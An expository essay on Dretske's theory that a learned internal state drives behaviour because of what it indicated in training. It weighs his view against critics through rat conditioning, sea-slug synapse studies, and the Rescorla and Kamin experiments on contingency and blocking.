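# Indication or correlation: what explains learned discriminative responses

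## Learned discrimination, natural signs and contingencies

In discrimination learning, an animal comes to respond when a stimulus is present and to hold back when it is absent. Experimental psychologists use it to find out what animals can perceive and what they learn from experience. Philosophers of mind are interested in it because it is perhaps the simplest case in which something inside an animal seems both to stand for something outside and to affect what the animal does. The American philosopher Fred Dretske based much of his account of belief on such cases in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). His account tries to explain why a trained inner state comes to drive behaviour, and his critics offer a rival explanation.

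The usual example is a hungry rat in a Skinner box, a small chamber with a bar, a lamp and a food dispenser. *Building Belief* (Stich 1990), a commentary on Dretske's book, describes one way to wire it. The experimenter closes a switch, which lights the lamp and also closes a second switch between the bar and the dispenser, so pressing the bar delivers food only while the light is on. At first the rat hits the bar only by accident. After training, it presses the bar as soon as the light goes on and leaves it alone when the light is off. A learned response that an animal makes when a stimulus is present and withholds when it is absent is called a discriminative response.

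F is the outside condition (the light's being on), M is the movement (pressing the bar), R is the reward or punishment (food), and C is an internal state of the rat that the light sets off, somewhere between the eye and the muscles. Before training, C occurs when the light comes on but has no effect on pressing. After training, C causes M. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, add that the light probably sets off a great many internal states, so C is whichever of them comes to control the movement. Dretske reserves the word "behaviour" for the whole process of C's causing M, so if the experimenter pushes the bar with the rat's paw, M occurs without any behaviour by the rat.

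Lockery and Stich's best case of a nervous system containing something that corresponds to C and M is the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. Experimenters paired activity in one of these sensory neurons with a shock to the tail. Afterwards that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal, but a neighbouring neuron whose activity they had not paired with the shock did not. So C is the firing of the paired neuron, F a touch on its patch of siphon, M the withdrawal and R the shock. The match with the rat is imperfect because the rat's learning is of a different kind, and in 1989 neurobiologists knew very little about how that kind works. Also, the slug's learning strengthened an existing connection rather than building a new one. Lockery and Stich don't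 think this is a problem for Dretske, and they seem to be right, since the thing to explain is why this connection grew stronger and its neighbour did not.

The rat's training is a case of operant conditioning, in which the reward depends on something the animal does. The rat gets food only if it presses the lever. In classical (or Pavlovian) conditioning, the reward depends on a stimulus and arrives whatever the animal does. Pavlov's dogs got meat powder after a bell whether or not they moved, and they came to salivate at the bell. Psychologists call the bell the conditioned stimulus and the meat powder the unconditioned stimulus. The rat's light is a discriminative stimulus, meaning that a response is rewarded when the light is present. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist the box is named after, held that a complete description of operant training must specify the stimulus, the response and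 the reinforcer (the reward that follows).

In practice the two kinds of conditioning are hard to separate. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, point out that any procedure which rewards a response in the presence of a stimulus also pairs that stimulus with the reward. The rat can learn both that light goes with food and that pressing brings food. Pairing alone can also produce movements that look operant. In one experiment they review, Brown and Jenkins lit a key shortly before each delivery of grain to pigeons, which received the grain whatever they did. Of 70 birds, 68 pecked the key at some point in 160 trials. Williams and Williams then withheld the grain on any trial in which the bird pecked. All ten birds trained under this rule from the start still began pecking, and nine of them continued.

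So some of the rat's pressing may occur because the light was paired with food, rather than because pressing in the light was rewarded. Lockery and Stich argue that both kinds of training raise the same question, which is why this C, rather than another, came to control this M. If so, the difference matters little to the philosophical dispute, and each side may use Pavlovian experiments in an argument about a rat that presses a bar.

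### The link to the light and the link to the food

Two connections must be in place before the rat can learn, and arguments about the case often fail to distinguish them. The sensory link is how dependably C occurs when, and only when, the light is on. The reward link is the connection between the light and the fact that pressing produces food. The sensory link runs through the rat's eye and brain, while the reward link runs through the experimenter's switches and has nothing to do with the rat's anatomy. In Stich's box, a single switch both turns on the light and makes the food available. The light itself does not make the food available, so cutting one wire would end the reward link while the lamp stayed on.

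Either link can be reliable when the other is not. Lockery and Stich imagine a box that rewards presses only while the light is on, and not every time. If it rewards four in five of those presses, and the box is otherwise dark, a rat with good eyes may have a C that occurs at every flash and never without one. The link between the light and C is then nearly perfect, while the link between the light and reward is only probable. The experimenter can tell which flashes will bring a reward for pressing by inspecting the box, but C does not distinguish them, because the mechanism that triggers it responds in the same way whether or not a press will be rewarded.

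In the reverse arrangement, the payoff link is perfect but the sensory link is poor. Every press in the light earns food and no press in the dark does, but the lamp is dim and stray reflections enter the box. If the light is on for 20 of 100 trials, and C occurs on 18 of those 20 and on 8 of the 80 dark trials, then the light is on for only 18 of C's 26 occurrences, about 69 per cent.

The distinction between the sensory link and the payoff link matters because Dretske's claim about the rat, that C indicated the light, concerns the sensory link. The statistics that experimenters usually set in a training schedule belong to the payoff link. So a rat's learning on a four-in-five schedule does not by itself show that its C failed to indicate anything. Using such a result against Dretske requires a further argument, and there may be one. If C must indicate that a press will now bring food, then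 C is as unreliable as the payoff link, because on one lit trial in five C will occur and a press will bring nothing.

### Signs and indication

Smoke means fire, and spots of a certain kind mean measles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts this use of "means" with the way sentences have meaning. Colleen's spots mean that she has measles only if she has it, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means that she has measles whether or not she does. Following Paul Grice, philosophers call the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. A natural sign is an event or condition with natural meaning. Its meaning does not depend on convention, and it cannot be false. For example, smoke from a theatre's smoke machine does not mean fire, even if people believe that it does.

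Indication is Dretske's name for the relation between a natural sign and the condition it is a sign of. The relation has two parts: the sign would not occur unless the condition held, and there is "some condition, lawful or otherwise, that explains the persistence of the correlation" (Dretske, quoted by Stich). The words "or otherwise" allow for signs whose correlation with the condition is not guaranteed by any law of nature.

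Dretske's own example is a doorbell. In his neighbourhood the bell would not be ringing unless someone were at the door, so its ringing indicates a visitor. This is true partly because squirrels and other animals don't press doorbells. If the local squirrels started pressing the button, the wiring would work as it does now, but the ringing would no longer mean that someone was at the door. It would not mean this even when someone was there, because a squirrel might have rung the bell instead. Dretske thought that many of the signs animals use to find food are similarly dependable only in the animal's habitat. Likewise, C in the rat indicates the light partly because nothing else in the box sets C off.

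Dretske's earlier account was stricter. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983), a signal carries the information that a condition holds only if the probability of the condition, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is exactly 1, and that probability must rest on a lawful dependence. The doorbell example relaxes the demand for a law. But indication on any given occasion still seems all-or-nothing, since the bell either would or would not have stayed silent without a visitor.

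Correlation is a weaker relation than indication. Two kinds of event correlate when they occur together more often than would be expected by chance, whatever the reason. Dretske's telephone example, with names added here, shows the difference. Suppose Ann happens to dial Bill's number whenever Carl dials Dora's. A log would show that Ann's dialling and the ringing of Dora's phone occur together. But if this is a coincidence, Dora's phone would have rung even if Ann had not dialled, so its ringing indicates nothing about Ann. Dretske put "correlation" in quotation marks when describing this case because he took probabilities to depend on lawful connections, which a coincidence does not change. As this section uses the term, the frequencies in the log are enough for correlation.

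Dretske's commentators have not always distinguished indication from correlation. Lockery and Stich introduce indication as strong correlation and a page later call it lawful correlation. The choice of words makes no difference in most examples, but it matters a good deal in the dispute about learning, because the critics can accept that C and the light occurred together in training and still deny that anything further about C explains what the rat learned.

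### Light and food over 100 trials

Contingency is the difference between the probability of an outcome when a stimulus is present and its probability when the stimulus is absent. It has been central to the study of conditioning for decades. Rescorla (1967) wrote in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures* that students of conditioning regarded the contingency between the conditioned and the unconditioned stimulus as vital to the definition of their subject. His experiments did much to show how contingency affects what animals learn.

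Suppose the rat presses the bar once on each of 100 trials, and the light is on for 20 of them. The dispenser is slightly faulty, so it sometimes fails to operate when the light is on and sometimes operates when the light is off.

| | Food | No food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Light off | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The calculation takes three lines:

- Probability of food given light: 16/20 = 0.80
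- Probability of food without light: 8/80 = 0.10
- Contingency of food on light: 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

If a and b are the two cells of the upper row and c and d are the two cells of the lower row, the general formula is Δp = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d). *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* credits this measure to Allan. Δp is positive when the outcome is more likely with the stimulus than without it, negative when it is less likely, and zero when it is equally likely either way.

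Light and food also correlate in this table. The light is on in 20 per cent of trials and food comes in 24 per cent, so by chance they would occur together on about 5 trials in 100, but they did so on 16. Correlation in this sense has no direction, so if light correlates with food, food correlates with light. Contingency does have a direction, and here the contingency of food on light is 0.70, while that of light on food is 16/24 − 4/76, or about 0.61.

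If the dispenser instead delivers food on 64 of the 80 dark trials, and the upper row of the table stays the same, the probability of food is 0.80 with or without the light, so the contingency is zero. The correlation is also zero, because light and food would now be expected to occur together on exactly 16 trials by chance. They still occur together on 16 trials, as before. Co-instantiation is this occurrence of two conditions together on particular occasions, and it remains even though the contingency and the correlation have disappeared.

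According to the review *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation*, repeatedly pairing a stimulus with reward does not necessarily condition an animal's behaviour or the responses of its neurons. If reward is just as frequent without the stimulus, the stimulus carries no specific information about reward.

Co-instantiation does not require repetition either. Dretske's thermometer reads 72°F in his room, and another room happens to be at 72°F too, so the reading and the other room's temperature occur together on that occasion. But the thermometer indicates only the temperature of his room. The reading would have been different if his room had been colder, whereas a colder temperature in the other room would not have changed it.

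All these notions apply to C and the light as well as to the light and food. In a well-run experiment, C occurred together with the light on particular training trials, C and the light correlated, the light was more likely given C than without it, and C indicated the light. Because all of these hold at once, we cannot tell from the ordinary rat which of them explains its learned response.

Dretske argues that C came to cause pressing because it indicated that the light was on. He calls this fact about C a structuring cause, meaning that it set the rat up so that C produces this movement and no other. His critics reply that the statistics of training, meaning which events occurred together and how often, already explain why C causes pressing, and that indication adds nothing.

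## Dretske's account: a state drives behaviour because of what it indicated in training

### Neural causes and the meaning of a belief

Fred gets up from his chair and walks to the kitchen. Asked why, he says he wanted a beer and thought there was one left in the fridge. A biologist could explain the same walk by describing the nerve impulses that made his muscles contract. Dretske began *Explaining Behavior* with an example of this sort. If biology can eventually account for every movement of Fred's legs, his belief about the beer seems to play no part in explaining why he went to the kitchen. Dretske thought that giving up Fred's explanation would mean giving up an idea of ourselves as agents. According to Lockery and Stich, Dretske's ultimate goal was to show how the psychological and neurobiological explanations can both be true.

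There are two problems here, and Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, reports that Dretske later admitted he had not clearly separated them in the book. The exclusion problem, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim described in general form, is that if nerve impulses are enough to produce a movement, a belief seems to contribute nothing. The relational problem is that what a belief means depends on how a brain state is related to things outside the head, such as a beer in a fridge, and it is hard to see how such a relation could affect a muscle. *It Is What You Think* quotes a comparison that Dretske used in 1990. A brick from Hoboken may break a window, but where it came from has nothing to do with why the window broke. Dretske also compared beliefs to the coins in a vending machine. Coins are money because of their place in an economy, but the machine responds only to their size,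 shape and density, so a worthless disc with the same physical properties would buy the same can of cola.

The rat's C seems to be in the same position as the coin. C affects the muscles because of how strongly it fires and what it connects to. Indicating the light is a relation between C and a lamp outside the rat's head. If C had the same connections but had never had anything to do with a light, the paw would still move in the same way the next time C fired. So Dretske has to find something that C's relation to the light explains and that C's firing and connections do not explain.

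### Triggers and wiring

Dretske first changes what needs explaining. As Ludwig points out, explaining why I raised my arm takes more than finding what caused it to rise, since an arm can rise without its owner's raising it. This is why Dretske counts the whole process of C's causing M as the rat's behaviour, not just the paw's movement. So a neuroscientist may explain why the paw moved without explaining why the rat pressed the bar.

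Dretske next distinguishes two kinds of cause that such a process can have. Lockery and Stich illustrate them with a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The rising temperature bent a metal strip in the thermostat, which closed a circuit and sent current to the door's motor. This explains what set the door off, but not why the thermostat is connected to the garage door rather than to the furnace or the doorbell. Your friend may have wired it that way after finding that opening the door cools the house, or to let the dog out in warm weather, or as a joke. The warmth is the triggering cause of the door's opening, and the friend's wiring is the structuring cause. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives another example, in which moving a mouse triggers the movement of a cursor, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring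 causes.

Ludwig describes a structuring cause as one that produces a condition the trigger needs in order to have its effect. The friend's wiring is therefore a cause of the door's opening today, along with the heat. It was also the triggering cause of the connection between the thermostat and the motor. So whether we call an event a triggering or a structuring cause depends on which effect we are asking about. Ludwig says Dretske made this clear only in a 1993 paper.

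*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that "cause" has two meanings in Dretske's work, for which Dutch has separate words, *oorzaak* (a cause) and *reden* (a reason). The objection has some merit. Stringing a wire is an event and has effects like any other event, but Dretske also treats the fact that C indicated the light as a structuring cause, and a fact is not an event. The simplest repair is to say that the structuring causes are the events of the rat's training, and that C's having indicated the light is the feature of those events that explains their effect. Ludwig states Dretske's view in roughly this way, and the change doesn't seem to weaken it.

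The distinction between triggers and wiring does not by itself favour Dretske over his critics. Someone who wires a thermostat to a garage door as a joke may not care that the strip indicates the temperature, but the wiring still has a structuring cause. Likewise, saying that C's control over pressing has a structuring cause in training means only that training made the rat a presser, which nobody denies. Lockery and Stich observe that a complete account of the circuitry would not explain why one rat presses when the light goes on and its identical twin does not. Explaining that requires knowing what happened to each rat, and Dretske makes a claim about which part of that history matters.

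### How an internal state gets a job

An engineer connects a thermostat's metal strip to the furnace because the strip's curve indicates the temperature. That fact about indication explains the wiring, but only because the engineer knows it and uses it, and such knowledge is among the things Dretske is trying to explain. He therefore needs a case in which a state comes to control a movement because of what it indicates, without anybody having to know what it indicates, and he finds one in operant conditioning.

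Suppose our rat has three internal states, one that occurs with the light, one with a tone and one with a smell. The light, tone and smell come and go independently, and at first none of the three states causes the rat to press. Only presses in the light earn food, so the light state is present whenever food arrives. The tone and smell states are sometimes present when food arrives and sometimes not, and presses made during them earn food no more often than other presses. Gradually the light state comes to cause pressing, and the other two do not. Lockery and Stich depict operant learning in much this way, with several internal states, several movements, and a reward that strengthens one of the many possible connections between them.

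This process, in which training gives an existing state control of a movement, is recruitment. Dretske adds that if training recruited C because C indicated the light, then C acquires an indicator function. Its function is to indicate the light, just as the function of the strip in the thermostat is to indicate the temperature. He writes that C "acquires its semantics, a genuine meaning" at the moment when the fact that it indicates F comes to explain something. A state with a function can fail to perform it. If a stray reflection sets off C in the dark, C does not indicate the light, although that is its function. On Dretske's view, this is a simple case of misrepresentation, which natural signs on their own do not allow.

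Dretske took his idea of belief from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong. On their view a belief is an internal map "by means of which we steer". To be a belief, a state must not only indicate something but also guide what the animal does because of what it indicates. The rat's C indicates only whether a light is on and guides only one movement. Lockery and Stich call it a "proto-belief". They report that Dretske saw only one major difference between states of this kind and a person's belief about the beer, which is that people have many more such states, in much richer networks.

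The account also needs desire, because the rat would not have learned anything if it had no interest in food. As Ludwig explains it, Dretske identifies a pure desire for R with the animal's tendency to link an indicator to a movement if the movement brings R when the indicator is present. A full explanation of why the rat presses therefore includes both what C indicated and what the rat wanted, just as Fred mentioned both the fridge and his wish for a beer.

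### The argument in steps

For the rat, Dretske's argument runs as follows:

1. When the rat presses the bar in response to the light, its behaviour is the process of C's causing M.
2. To explain why the rat behaves in this way and not in some other, we have to explain why C causes M, so we need a structuring cause.
3. C did not cause M before training. It came to do so because food followed the presses that the rat made while C was occurring.
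4. Training gave C this control over M because C indicated F.
5. So the fact that C indicated F helps to explain why C causes M, and therefore helps to explain the rat's behaviour.
6. A state that gains control of a movement because it indicated a condition acquires the function of indicating that condition, and so represents it.
7. So C represents F, and the fact that gave C this meaning also explains the rat's behaviour.

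The dispute about learning is over premise 4. Premise 3 is only the claim that food followed presses made during C, so a critic can accept it while denying that C had to indicate anything. If premise 4 is false, the other premises do not establish 5, and C does not meet the condition in premise 6 for representing the light.

Lockery and Stich support premise 4 by arguing that C would not have gained control over pressing if the reward had not depended on the light. This is surely right, but it concerns the link between the light and the reward. If the wire that makes food available when the lamp is lit were cut, C would still indicate the light just as well, but it would gain no control over pressing.

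A better test of premise 4 keeps the reward link and breaks the sensory link. Suppose C had occurred at random, whether the light was on or off. Presses made during C would have earned food no more often than other presses, and C would have gained no special control. So C's relation to the light matters to what the rat learns. But a C that occurs at random neither indicates the light nor correlates with it, so we can't use this thought experiment to determine which of the two relations the learning depends on.

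The strength of premise 4 depends on how strictly we read "indicated". Ludwig takes Dretske to mean that the probability of F, given the sign and certain fixed background conditions, is one. He says *Explaining Behavior* is not explicit about this, but that Dretske made it clear in his 1990 reply to reviewers. On this reading, the premise is a strong claim about an ordinary laboratory rat. Critics have asked whether a rat could learn with a less reliable C, and whether it might be enough that C and the light occurred together on the training trials.

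### Why the animal has to learn for itself

Many animals respond to things without having learned to. Dretske discusses a moth that takes evasive action when it hears the cries of a hunting bat. Some state in the moth's hearing system occurs when a bat is near and causes the evasive flight. One might think that evolution plays the same role here as training does for the rat. The moth's ancestors had a state that indicated bats, this state saved some of them, and so present-day moths are wired this way.

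Dretske does not think this makes the moth's flight an action done for a reason. Natural selection explains why nearly all moths have this wiring, but this moth has it because of the genes it inherited. Its internal state would cause the same flight even if the state had never indicated a bat during the moth's life, for example because the moth grew up among machines that make similar sounds. So what the state indicates in this moth does not explain why it causes the flight.

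If a club admits only people over six feet tall, that rule explains why everyone in the club is tall, but not why Alice, a member, is tall. Her genes and diet explain that. Dretske thinks selection likewise explains the make-up of a population of moths, but not the wiring of any one moth. The rat is different because its C had no control over pressing until the rat was in the box. Something that happened to this rat changed C's role, and if premise 4 is true, the role changed because of what this rat's C indicated at the time.

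Karen Neander, a philosopher of biology, disputed the comparison with the club. She argued that selection can help explain why an individual has the traits it has, because past selection affects which combinations of genes later animals are likely to inherit. If she is right, the difference between the moth and the rat is less sharp than Dretske needs. His argument about the rat would survive, though, because it depends on what happens in learning, not on a claim about what doesn't happen in evolution.

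Dretske rests much of his account of belief on simple conditioning because individual learning is his only case in which a fact about the animal's own state explains what the state does, without a designer. What the strip indicates is a structuring cause of the thermostat's wiring, but only through an engineer's beliefs. No engineer wired the moth, but on Dretske's view its wiring isn't explained by anything that the moth's own state indicates.

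### The sea slug's synapse

Dretske's account assumes that nervous systems contain identifiable states that respond to particular conditions, that particular movements start from particular places in the brain, and that learning selectively connects the two. Lockery and Stich asked whether neurobiologists had found anything like this. They thought the evidence for indicators was ample, since Mountcastle's work on touch and Hubel and Wiesel's on vision had identified brain activity that varies with particular stimuli. Physiologists had also known since Sherrington's time that stimulating the right part of the brain or spinal cord can produce a twitch, a scratch or a blink. They knew much less about how learning connects indicators to movements, and the best evidence came from Pavlovian conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia*.

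More than 20 sensory neurons serve the slug's siphon, and each responds to touch on its own region of skin. A shock to the tail makes the slug withdraw its gill much more strongly than a light touch does. The shock also excites a facilitating interneuron, a nerve cell that can strengthen the synapses, or junctions, between sensory and motor neurons. When the sensory neuron paired with the shock came to drive gill withdrawal more strongly and its unpaired neighbour did not, physiologists traced the change to the paired neuron's synapse with the motor neuron.

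Lockery and Stich saw a striking resemblance to Dretske's picture. Out of many connections between a C and an M, reinforcement strengthened the one from the C that indicated the stimulus predicting the shock. They argued that, for Dretske's purposes, it is enough if this C's indicator properties explain why its connection was the one strengthened. They also noted that the principles of simple Pavlovian conditioning can, at least in theory, be used to model more complex learning, including operant conditioning like the rat's.

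The slug is good evidence that selective recruitment happens and that a fairly simple mechanism can produce it, but it is weaker evidence for premise 4. The change at the synapse depends on the neuron firing shortly before the shock. In one of the experiments that Lockery and Stich cite, Edgar Walters and John Byrne made single sensory neurons fire by injecting an electric current, without touching the skin. The connections of neurons that fired just before a tail shock still grew stronger than those of neurons whose firing they had not paired with the shock. On those trials the firing did not indicate a touch, because the current had caused it.

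Dretske could answer that nobody injects current into slugs in the sea. There, a neuron of this kind usually fires before a painful event because something has touched the slug, and the neuron indicates the touch. Indication may then explain why the firing and the painful event came close together, even though the synapse responds only to the firing and what follows it. This seems a fair answer, but it moves indication one step back, to explaining why the events occurred together, and a critic will ask why a good correlation between touch and firing would not explain that equally well.

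### Past training and present behaviour

Suppose the experimenter trained the rat on Monday, and on Thursday the light goes on and the rat presses the bar. The light sets off C, and C moves the paw through connections that are now strong. What C indicated on Monday explains how those connections became strong, but it doesn't seem to be doing anything on Thursday. Kim, Terence Horgan, Lynne Rudder Baker and Daniel Dennett all raised objections of this general kind soon after Dretske's book appeared. They complained that he had changed the subject. He explains why a certain type of state causes a certain type of movement, whereas they wanted to know how the meaning of a belief makes a difference each time the belief causes something.

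Dretske can reply that past events often explain present ones in this way. The garage door opened this afternoon partly because somebody ran a wire last year. If the rat's behaviour on Thursday is the process of C's causing M, then whatever made C a cause of M helps explain that behaviour. Dretske again argued in 2004 that representational facts can be structuring causes of behaviour even though biological events trigger it. The reply seems right as a defence of structuring causes, because an event can help explain behaviour that occurs days later.

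Ludwig doubts that we are asking about such things when we ask why somebody did something. If you became convinced that a man had come into existence five minutes ago, you would still be comfortable saying that he opened the window because he wanted fresh air, even though he has no learning history. On Dretske's account he would have no reasons, because nothing ever recruited his internal states. Ludwig admits that some philosophers would object that such a man has no thoughts, and he does not rest his case on the example. The example is perhaps more useful with rats, about which people have fewer firm intuitions. A cell-for-cell copy of the trained rat, made by accident a minute ago, would press when the light came on, because its wiring is enough to produce the movement whether or not it has a proto-belief.

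He does rest his case on timing. C acquires the function of indicating the light only when training has recruited it, and by then C already causes M. So having that function cannot be what made C a cause of M. At most, C's earlier indication of the light did that. On Dretske's own view, however, what C represents depends on its function and not just on what it indicates. C therefore acquires its meaning too late for that meaning to explain why C causes M. Richardson (1996) says in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* that Baker accused Dretske's theory of being circular.

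Ludwig also puts the difficulty as a formal argument. Dretske defines representation roughly as follows:

- C represents F if and only if C came to cause some movement because it indicated F.

Now suppose we explain the rat's behaviour by citing what C represents:

- C causes M because C represents F.

If we replace "C represents F" with its definition, and allow that C still causes the movement, we get:

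- C causes M because (C causes some movement because C indicated F).

Whatever explains why C causes M also explains why C causes some movement or other. So we can also write:

- C causes some movement because (C causes some movement because C indicated F).

Ludwig calls this last statement nonsense. If C's having indicated F explains why C causes a movement, the fact that it explains this does no further explaining. Similarly, if a house burned down because of a short circuit, it would be odd to add that the house burned down because it burned down because of a short circuit.

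Dretske heard an early version of this objection at a conference in 1991. He replied that C's representational properties did not cause the wiring but are still relevant to explaining it, because they point to the properties that did. This is a better reply than Ludwig allows. A sunburn is by definition a burn that the sun caused. If I say that Fred's neck is red because he has sunburn, I have told you that sunlight reddened it, even though the burn's being a sunburn did not cause the redness. In the same way, someone who says that C causes pressing because it represents the light can be telling us that C's earlier relation to the light gave it control over pressing.

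Ludwig asks why we should use a pointer when we could mention what C indicated in the past. One possible answer is that we can often tell what an animal or a person takes to be true without knowing anything about its training. But his main objection still stands, because Dretske set out to show that meaning makes a causal difference, and a pointer to a cause is not itself a cause.

It would not help Dretske to drop the reference to function and say that C represents F whenever C indicated F in the past. What C represents could then explain the wiring, but almost everything that has lasted for any length of time has indicated something. A wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of vigorous growth, so it would represent that year just as C represents the light. Ludwig concludes that Dretske's notion of meaning either explains nothing or applies to nearly everything.

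The exclusion problem also returns. Ludwig, who refers to Kim for the general argument, points out that the wiring has neural causes too. Each synapse that changed during the rat's training did so because of what nearby cells were doing at the time. If the neural trigger of a movement threatens to leave the rat's proto-belief with no causal role, the neural causes of the wiring threaten to do the same to C's past indication. In his 1991 replies, Dretske agreed that his account should primarily address the relational problem of how a meaning that lies partly outside the head could explain behaviour. As an answer to Kim, this mostly narrows Dretske's claim. Ludwig also finds it hard to reconcile with the book, where Dretske's only reason for taking meaning to be relational and historical was that it could then explain behaviour.

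Dretske's account can be defended further than he seems to have defended it in these replies. A record of every nerve impulse in the rat's head during training would show food arriving repeatedly after presses made during C. It would not explain why the food kept arriving then, because it would not include the lamp, the switches or the dispenser. To explain the pattern, we have to say that food was available only in the light and that C was related to the light in some dependable way. Ludwig holds that reasons and neural causes need not compete, since reasons may depend on neural facts as the solidity of a desk depends on its microstructure. What C indicated cannot depend on neural facts alone, because it involves a lamp. But an explanation that cites what C indicated need not compete with a neural explanation either, if it explains why the events in the neural explanation formed the pattern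 they did.

Ludwig also objects that explaining how a state came to cause one movement does not explain why it later causes another. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, return the insult, or start planning your downfall, depending on my temper and on what else I believe and want. Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a flexible role, in which its effects depend on the other states present. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement could produce such a role, because reinforcement responds to what reaches the animal's senses and not to the distant conditions that the state indicates. This difficulty is serious for the belief about the beer but less so for the rat, whose C has one regular effect, at least while the rat is hungry.

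Dretske's replies answer the objection that what happened in training cannot explain what the rat does on Thursday. But they do not show that C's meaning on Thursday helps to move the paw, and the cases of the five-minute man and the copied rat suggest that it doesn't. His account therefore doesn't show that beliefs make a difference through their meaning on each occasion.

But this failure leaves open whether indication explains learning. Ludwig says that, on Dretske's account, C's earlier indication of the light explains why C causes pressing, and he objects only to calling this an explanation in terms of the rat's reasons. One could give up the claim that C's present meaning moves the paw and still keep premise 4. Whether premise 4 is true depends on what an animal's learning responds to.

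## What conditioning experiments show about the statistics animals learn

### Shocks with and without a tone

In Stich's box, light and food go together on every measure, so an experimenter has to separate the measures to find out which one matters to a rat. Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, did this with electric shocks and a tone, the conditioned stimulus (CS). His rats first learned to press a bar for food. He then took the bars away and gave each rat five daily two-hour sessions, each with 12 two-minute tones and some half-second shocks through the floor. Only the number and timing of the shocks differed between groups. Later the rats pressed for food again while he sounded the tone without shocks.

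A rat that fears the tone presses the bar less while the tone plays. Rescorla measured this with a suppression ratio, A/(A + B), where A is the rate of pressing during the tone and B is the rate just before it. A ratio of 0.5 means the tone made no difference, and a ratio of 0 means the rat stopped pressing. Here F is the tone, R is the shock, and M is the rat's pause in pressing.

The first experiment used 24 rats in three groups of eight. One group got 12 shocks a session at random times. Since tones filled a fifth of the session, about 2.4 of those shocks fell during a tone. For the second group, Rescorla used the same schedule but left out every shock that would have fallen between tones, leaving about 2.4 a session. The third group also got about 2.4 shocks a session, but at random times. Only the rats whose shocks all came during tones slowed down sharply when they heard one. The rats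 with 12 random shocks hardly reacted to the tone, even though they had received just as many shocks during it.

Rescorla then divided 80 rats into ten groups and set the probability of a shock in any two-minute period separately for periods with and without the tone. With the tone it was 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, and without the tone it was the same or lower. More shocks during the tone made the rats more afraid of it, and more shocks at other times made them less afraid of it. When the two probabilities were equal, the tone had little or no effect. Rats with a probability of 0.1 during the tone and 0 otherwise feared the tone considerably more than rats with a probability of 0.4 throughout, even though they could expect only about 6 shocks during the 60 tones of their training, compared with about 24 for the other group.

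All these rats heard the same tone, so C, the internal state it set off, presumably indicated the tone equally well in every group. Whether C came to interrupt pressing depended on the reward link, which here was a link to shock instead of food. The philosopher Carol Slater later used Rescorla's results in an objection to Dretske. On their own, though, the results are compatible with premise 4, the claim that training gave C its control because C indicated F. Indicating the tone was not enough for C to gain control, but premise 4 is about why C gained control in the cases where it did.

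A stimulus can also gain control over behaviour without ever occurring together with the outcome. In an earlier experiment, which Rescorla summarises in the same paper, one group of dogs got shocks only when a signal was off, and the signal came to reduce their fear. So a critic of Dretske who explains learning by what occurred together in training must also count what occurred separately. Rescorla also used this finding to argue against the idea that animals learn from every pairing and that shocks at other times merely distract them from the tone. Distraction could explain why a tone has no effect, but not why a signal reduces fear.

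Animals also learn when the outcome follows on only some trials, which psychologists call partial reinforcement. Three of Rescorla's groups got shocks only during tones, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, when about nine tones in ten passed without a shock, the tone slowed the rats' pressing. The pressing itself was also partially reinforced, because food became available only once every two minutes on average and most presses earned nothing. These odds describe the reward link, as they do for the box that rewards four presses in five, and do not show that C failed to indicate the tone.

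### Blocking and overshadowing

Kamin reported in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* that animals often don't learn about a stimulus that makes an outcome more likely, although Rescorla's results might suggest that they always do. Like Rescorla, he worked with rats that pressed a bar for food, and he used the same kind of suppression ratio. Four times a day the rats got a three-minute signal that ended with a shock. The signal was a noise, a light, or both together. At the end of training he turned on the light alone.

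| Training | Median suppression ratio to the light |
|---|---|
| 8 trials with light and noise together | 0.05 |
| 16 trials with noise, then 8 with light and noise together | 0.45 |
| 8 trials with light and noise together, then 16 with noise | 0.25 |
| 24 trials with noise | 0.44 |

After eight trials with the light and noise together, the light normally made a rat stop almost completely. But if the rat had already learned that the noise brought a shock, the same eight trials taught it almost nothing about the light, an effect psychologists call blocking. These rats had a suppression ratio of 0.45, about the same as rats for which the light had never come before a shock.

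Kamin got the same result in *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* when he swapped the roles of light and noise. The ratio was again 0.45 when the rats had 24 trials with light and noise together instead of 8. When they had only four earlier trials of noise, too few to learn about it fully, the ratio was 0.26, so the block was partial.

Kamin's results indicate that the rats noticed the light. On the first trial that added it to the familiar noise, the median ratio of 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so the light made them slightly less afraid before any shock could have taught them about it. When Kamin stopped the shocks as soon as he added the light, the rats quickly learned that the combination was safe. After one such trial their ratio was 0.31, compared with 0.02 for rats that had heard the noise alone without a shock.

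So the light set off some internal state in these rats, at least at first. Kamin could not rule out that they stopped perceiving the light once it proved redundant. If they did, their C no longer indicated the light on the later trials, and Dretske could easily explain blocking. Kamin preferred the explanation that the rats still perceive the light but learn about it only if the shock surprises them. When he raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps as he added the light, the ratio fell to 0.14. Rats that had received 4 milliamps from the beginning had a ratio of 0.36, so the change mattered rather than the strength of the shock.

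Blocking is hard to explain by simply counting events. The blocked light always came before a shock. Among trials with noise, the contingency of shock on light was zero, since a shock came on 8 of 8 trials with the light and 16 of 16 without it. But the rats in the third row of the table had exactly the same trials in a different order, and they feared the light more, even though four days without the light had probably weakened their fear. Control groups showed that delay alone has this effect. What a rat learns from a trial therefore depends on what it has already learned, which a table of totals leaves out.

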